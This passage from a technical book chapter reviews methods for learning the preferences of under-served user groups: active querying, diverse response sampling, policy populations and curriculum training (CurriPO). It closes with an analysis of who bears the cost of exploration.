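Asking the most productive people is also risky. The chapter's running example is an AI assistant for scientists who review papers. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while an equally expert postdoc writes 400-word reviews at midnight. A developer who mistakes length for expertise collects more data from the professor. The assistant then suits the professor better, so the professor uses it more.

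The chapter models this as a loop in which better-served groups get more questions, and the quality of service grows as a power of the number of questions. With an exponent of 1.2, a 10% lead becomes an 80% lead after ten rounds. However, additional data usually bring diminishing returns, which means an exponent below 1. At 0.5, the same lead shrinks to about 1% after three rounds. The runaway growth therefore depends on an exponent above 1, an assumption the chapter illustrates with simulated reviewers but doesn't test on real ones.

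### Filling the gaps in one person's data

A person may have answered many questions without being asked the ones that matter. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) address this in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* by starting from a fixed dataset and then asking the person being served a limited number of extra questions. They model each person's reward as a weighted sum of d known features.

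The method begins by estimating everybody's weights θ and pooling the data of people who seem alike. It connects two people only if

‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ < γ − α(c₁ + c₂).

Here γ is a threshold, α is a safety factor of at least 1, and c₁ and c₂ are the two people's margins of error. Each margin depends on the direction in feature space that the person's comparisons cover worst. Someone whose thousands of comparisons are all about length therefore still has a wide margin and may stay unconnected. A higher γ pools more data but includes more people with different tastes.

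The system then chooses the extra questions. Let z be the difference between two responses' features, and let H be the information matrix, which adds up zzᵀ over the pooled comparisons, plus a small constant. The next question is the prompt and pair of responses with the largest value of

√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

In the earlier case with two features, suppose the information about reading time is 100 and the information about thoroughness is 4. A pair that differs by one unit in reading time scores √(1/100) = 0.1, while one that differs by one unit in thoroughness scores √(1/4) = 0.5, so the system asks about thoroughness. After 96 such questions, the information about both features is 100. Another 96 comparisons in the old proportions would have raised the information about thoroughness only from 4 to about 8.

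Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, the learned policy falls short of the person's best policy by at most an amount proportional to

√d · (1 + γ√n) / √(λ + k/d),

where n is the number of pooled comparisons from people with different tastes, k is the number of extra questions, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H after those questions. In the example, λ rises from 4 to 100. When only one direction is poorly covered, a chosen comparison can be worth as much as d ordinary ones. This assumes that the system can find two responses that differ in any direction it likes, which is doubtful for text.

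The margins of error are also very conservative. With 768 features and 1,000 comparisons per person, as in the paper's experiments, each margin exceeds 1 at any regularisation setting, while two people's weights can differ by at most 2. Any threshold low enough to guarantee that people with different tastes are not grouped together would therefore connect nobody. The experiments must have used settings that this guarantee does not cover.

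The results are nevertheless encouraging. The researchers used judgements of Reddit summaries from 42 annotators who had each supplied more than 1,000. The annotators' true preferences are unknown, so the researchers treated a policy fitted to all the annotators' data as the best one. The system started with 20% of the data and then chose 500 more questions to ask. Its shortfall from the best policy was 57.5% smaller than with 500 randomly chosen questions. On simulated data with 40 users in eight clusters, the improvement was 18%.

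The paper's "imbalance" refers to features that the data cover poorly, not to small groups. Small groups may still benefit, because someone with few like-minded people in the dataset has little pooled data and more gaps to fill. But the experiment left out the 34 annotators with the fewest judgements, one of whom had supplied only two, so it provides little evidence about people who rarely take part.

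### Responses that differ enough to reveal a preference

More questions to members of N help only if the responses differ in ways they care about. The Community Alignment researchers tested whether ordinary candidate responses are too alike for this. They took about 5,500 training prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the data:

- responses sampled independently from one Llama model with 70 billion parameters;
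- PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models;
- sets of four responses that the same Llama model wrote together, after an instruction to "represent diverse values".

GPT-4o then played an annotator who cared about one particular value, picking the response in each set that best expressed it. The researchers trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the new models' responses with the original model's. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new response after DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. 50% means that training had no effect.

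| Value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular and rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Economic and physical security | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers call the third approach negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. Across four training methods, two model sizes and four values, it gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases.

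This is because the responses in each set are more varied. When 21 models each wrote four responses together, rather than independently, to everyday requests, the share of sets with at least one response expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%. For economic and physical security, the share rose from 30% to 53%. If each independent response had the same small chance of expressing traditional values, a set would need about 23 of them to reach 60%, far more than a person could sensibly compare.

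GPT-4o acted as both annotator and examiner, which is acceptable in a test of whether a preference can be learned at all. But each training set contained only choices that reflected a single, consistent taste. In a mixed dataset, a pooled reward model would still follow the majority. Varied candidates reveal N's preference, but the developer still has to use that information, for instance through a reward model that depends on the user.

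Asking for responses with diverse values may also miss the relevant difference. In the sleep-advice example, A and B differ in length and layout, but a model could write four responses that express different values and are all long plans.

The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four responses at a time. In the first turn of each conversation, three came from negatively correlated sampling and one was an ordinary Llama response. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how opinions divide. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which should make individual preferences easier to learn. For 44% of the comparisons, annotators explained their choice in writing.

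### A population of policies

A developer can also get variety by training several policies at once. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) studies simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. The movements of a single policy trained on the current reward become more and more alike, and people judge similar movements inconsistently. PB² trains three policies and collects comparisons between them.

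One policy, the anchor, maximises the learned reward alone. Each of the others maximises

learned reward + λ · log q(i | s),

where q(i | s) is the probability that a classifier, shown the robot's state s, assigns to policy i. If the classifier always recognises the policy, the added term is zero. If it can't tell the three policies apart, the term is λ · log(1/3), or about −1.1λ. Each policy therefore gains by being recognisable. It receives this term only while its learned reward is at least 90% of the anchor's, which limits how much quality it can give up for variety.

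With perfect simulated judges, PB² and the strongest single-policy method performed about equally well on walking and running tasks. PB² did better when judges answered at random on pairs of similar quality, scoring about 750 on one walking task compared with about 400 for the single-policy method. In a maze task, PB² scored lowest of five methods after 8 comparisons but highest after 20. Each maze result is an average of only five runs, which varied a lot.

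All three policies share one reward model and there are no user groups, so the experiments don't show whether PB² helps minorities. The 90% rule could even prevent it from helping them, because the rule depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. If A scores 10 and B scores 9.34, a policy that always gives B gets at least 90% of the anchor's reward and keeps its bonus for being different. If A scores 1 and B scores 0.34, the same policy loses the bonus and moves back towards A, although the gap is still 0.66. Limiting the gap instead of the ratio would avoid this problem.

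### Behaviour that is hard to reach

The earlier formulas for the best policy assume that training finds it, but training can fail even with an accurate reward model for each user. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, find that this often happens for users whose preferred behaviour is very different from the starting policy's. Their method, CurriPO, trains policies for easier users first and uses them as intermediate steps towards policies for harder users.

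CurriPO keeps every policy it has trained. At each stage, it tests all of them briefly and scores their behaviour with every user's reward model. A score of 0.7 means that, by this user's reward model, the behaviour beats 70% of a pool of recorded behaviour. CurriPO then follows these steps:

1. Find each user's best score across the stored policies.
2. Ignore users whose best score is below 0.6, since their goals are still too far away.
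3. Among the rest, pick the user with the lowest best score.
4. Start from the stored policy that suits this user best, train it on this user's reward with a KL penalty, and store the result.

If three users have best scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.30, CurriPO trains for the second user. The new policy may also raise the third user's best score above 0.6, in which case CurriPO trains for that user next. Training stops when every user's best score reaches 0.9 or the budget runs out. Each user then gets the stored policy that their reward model ranks highest.

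The KL penalty uses a new reference policy at every stage, so small changes add up, as they can in the sampling loop. This is intended in CurriPO, which keeps the old policies, so nobody loses behaviour they already liked.

The experiments used two simple simulated robots, a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper. Each scripted user had a target speed, and in the harder tasks also a target energy use or height. Satisfaction is 1 when the robot matches the user's targets exactly and falls towards 0 as its behaviour moves away from them. The table shows average satisfaction for 12 and 100 users whose choices contained no errors.

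| Task | Separate training, 12 / 100 | With novelty bonus, 12 / 100 | CurriPO, 12 / 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, speed | 0.341 / 0.352 | 0.388 / 0.344 | 0.514 / 0.512 |
| Runner, speed and energy | 0.215 / 0.227 | 0.239 / 0.221 | 0.318 / 0.319 |
| Hopper, speed | 0.250 / 0.309 | 0.260 / 0.318 | 0.355 / 0.415 |
| Hopper, speed and height | 0.175 / 0.142 | 0.157 / 0.145 | 0.328 / 0.280 |

CurriPO also ranked first on every task when the choices contained errors, but its average satisfaction reached at most about half of the maximum. The worst-off user's satisfaction improved more in relative terms than the average did. With 100 users on the runner's speed task, that user's satisfaction was 0.235 under CurriPO and 0.001 under separate training.

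A novelty bonus is a common form of deliberate exploration. It rewards a policy for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not they bring the robot closer to what the user wants. With 100 users, the bonus left average satisfaction across the four tasks unchanged at about 0.26.

Longer training didn't help the hardest cases either. For a user who wanted the runner to reach a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 when Kim and Choi increased training from 400,000 to 3.2 million steps. CurriPO reached 0.445 for that target, but only 0.128 when the researchers shuffled the order of the intermediate users, so both the intermediate users and their order seem to matter.

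The disadvantage in these results differs from majority-group bias. In the speed tasks, users' targets were spread evenly over the range, so people who wanted high speeds were no rarer than those who wanted low ones. A hard-to-reach group could even be a majority. Numbers still matter, though, because CurriPO needs users with intermediate wishes, and it has none to draw on for somebody whose taste is far from everyone else's.

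CurriPO also assumes things that a minority usually lacks, including an accurate reward model and examples of the behavior it prefers. Every user's reward model predicted at least 90% of held-out choices correctly. The researchers trained those models on recorded movements from policies they had already trained to run at various speeds. In a live system that had never produced fast running, users could not have expressed a preference for it.

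Kim and Choi leave language models to future work. The problem may be less severe for language models, since in the Community Alignment experiment a single instruction was enough to produce responses that a model rarely gives by default.

### Who pays for exploration

CurriPO explores in simulation, so no user experiences a failed attempt. The other methods take people's time or show them responses that may suit them badly. Quotas put more of the work on small groups. If N makes up 20% of the population and supplies half of the comparisons, each member of N answers four times as many questions as each member of M. If N makes up 1%, each member answers 99 times as many. Members of small groups may also have little time to spare, like the postdoc in the reviewing example.

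Developers take on part of this burden when they pay annotators. Community Alignment's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Product users who answer extra questions usually get nothing in return, except perhaps better responses later. Liu and colleagues' method has an advantage here because the person who answers the questions is the one who benefits.

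The burden on users also depends on how they see the unfamiliar response. If A and B appear side by side, everybody can use the one they prefer, and they mainly have to do extra reading. If B replaces A, some people get a worse answer. The five-country survey suggests this could be common. Americans chose an ordinary Llama response over three alternatives 61% of the time, compared with only 35% for Indians.

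Suppose a developer shows B instead of A to randomly chosen users until 500 members of N have reacted to it, and learns users' groups only afterwards. Each member of M is 60 percentage points less likely to get the response they would have chosen, and each member of N is 80 points more likely. After that, the system gives B to members of N. The last column shows how many later requests from N are needed for the gains to offset the net loss.

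| N's share | Users who see B | Fewer pleased in M | More pleased in N | Later requests from N to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,500 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 5,700 | 400 | 6,625 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 29,700 | 400 | 36,625 |

Members of M might object that exploration gives them worse responses for a benefit they will never receive. Members of N could answer that without exploration they will get the wrong response nine times out of ten indefinitely. The developer can avoid much of this conflict if it can identify members of N in advance. Showing B to 500 of them and nobody else pleases 400 more people and leaves members of M unaffected. For very small groups, recruiting members directly therefore gives far fewer people a worse response than experimenting on everybody does.

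Exploration can also burden minority users, as in the earlier example with two bridges. A limit on average losses, like the one in PB², would not necessarily protect them. If all groups start with the same reward and the average may fall by 10%, a group making up 5% of users could lose all of its reward without breaching the limit. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, but the developer would have to estimate each group's losses, which is hard for a group that has supplied few comparisons.
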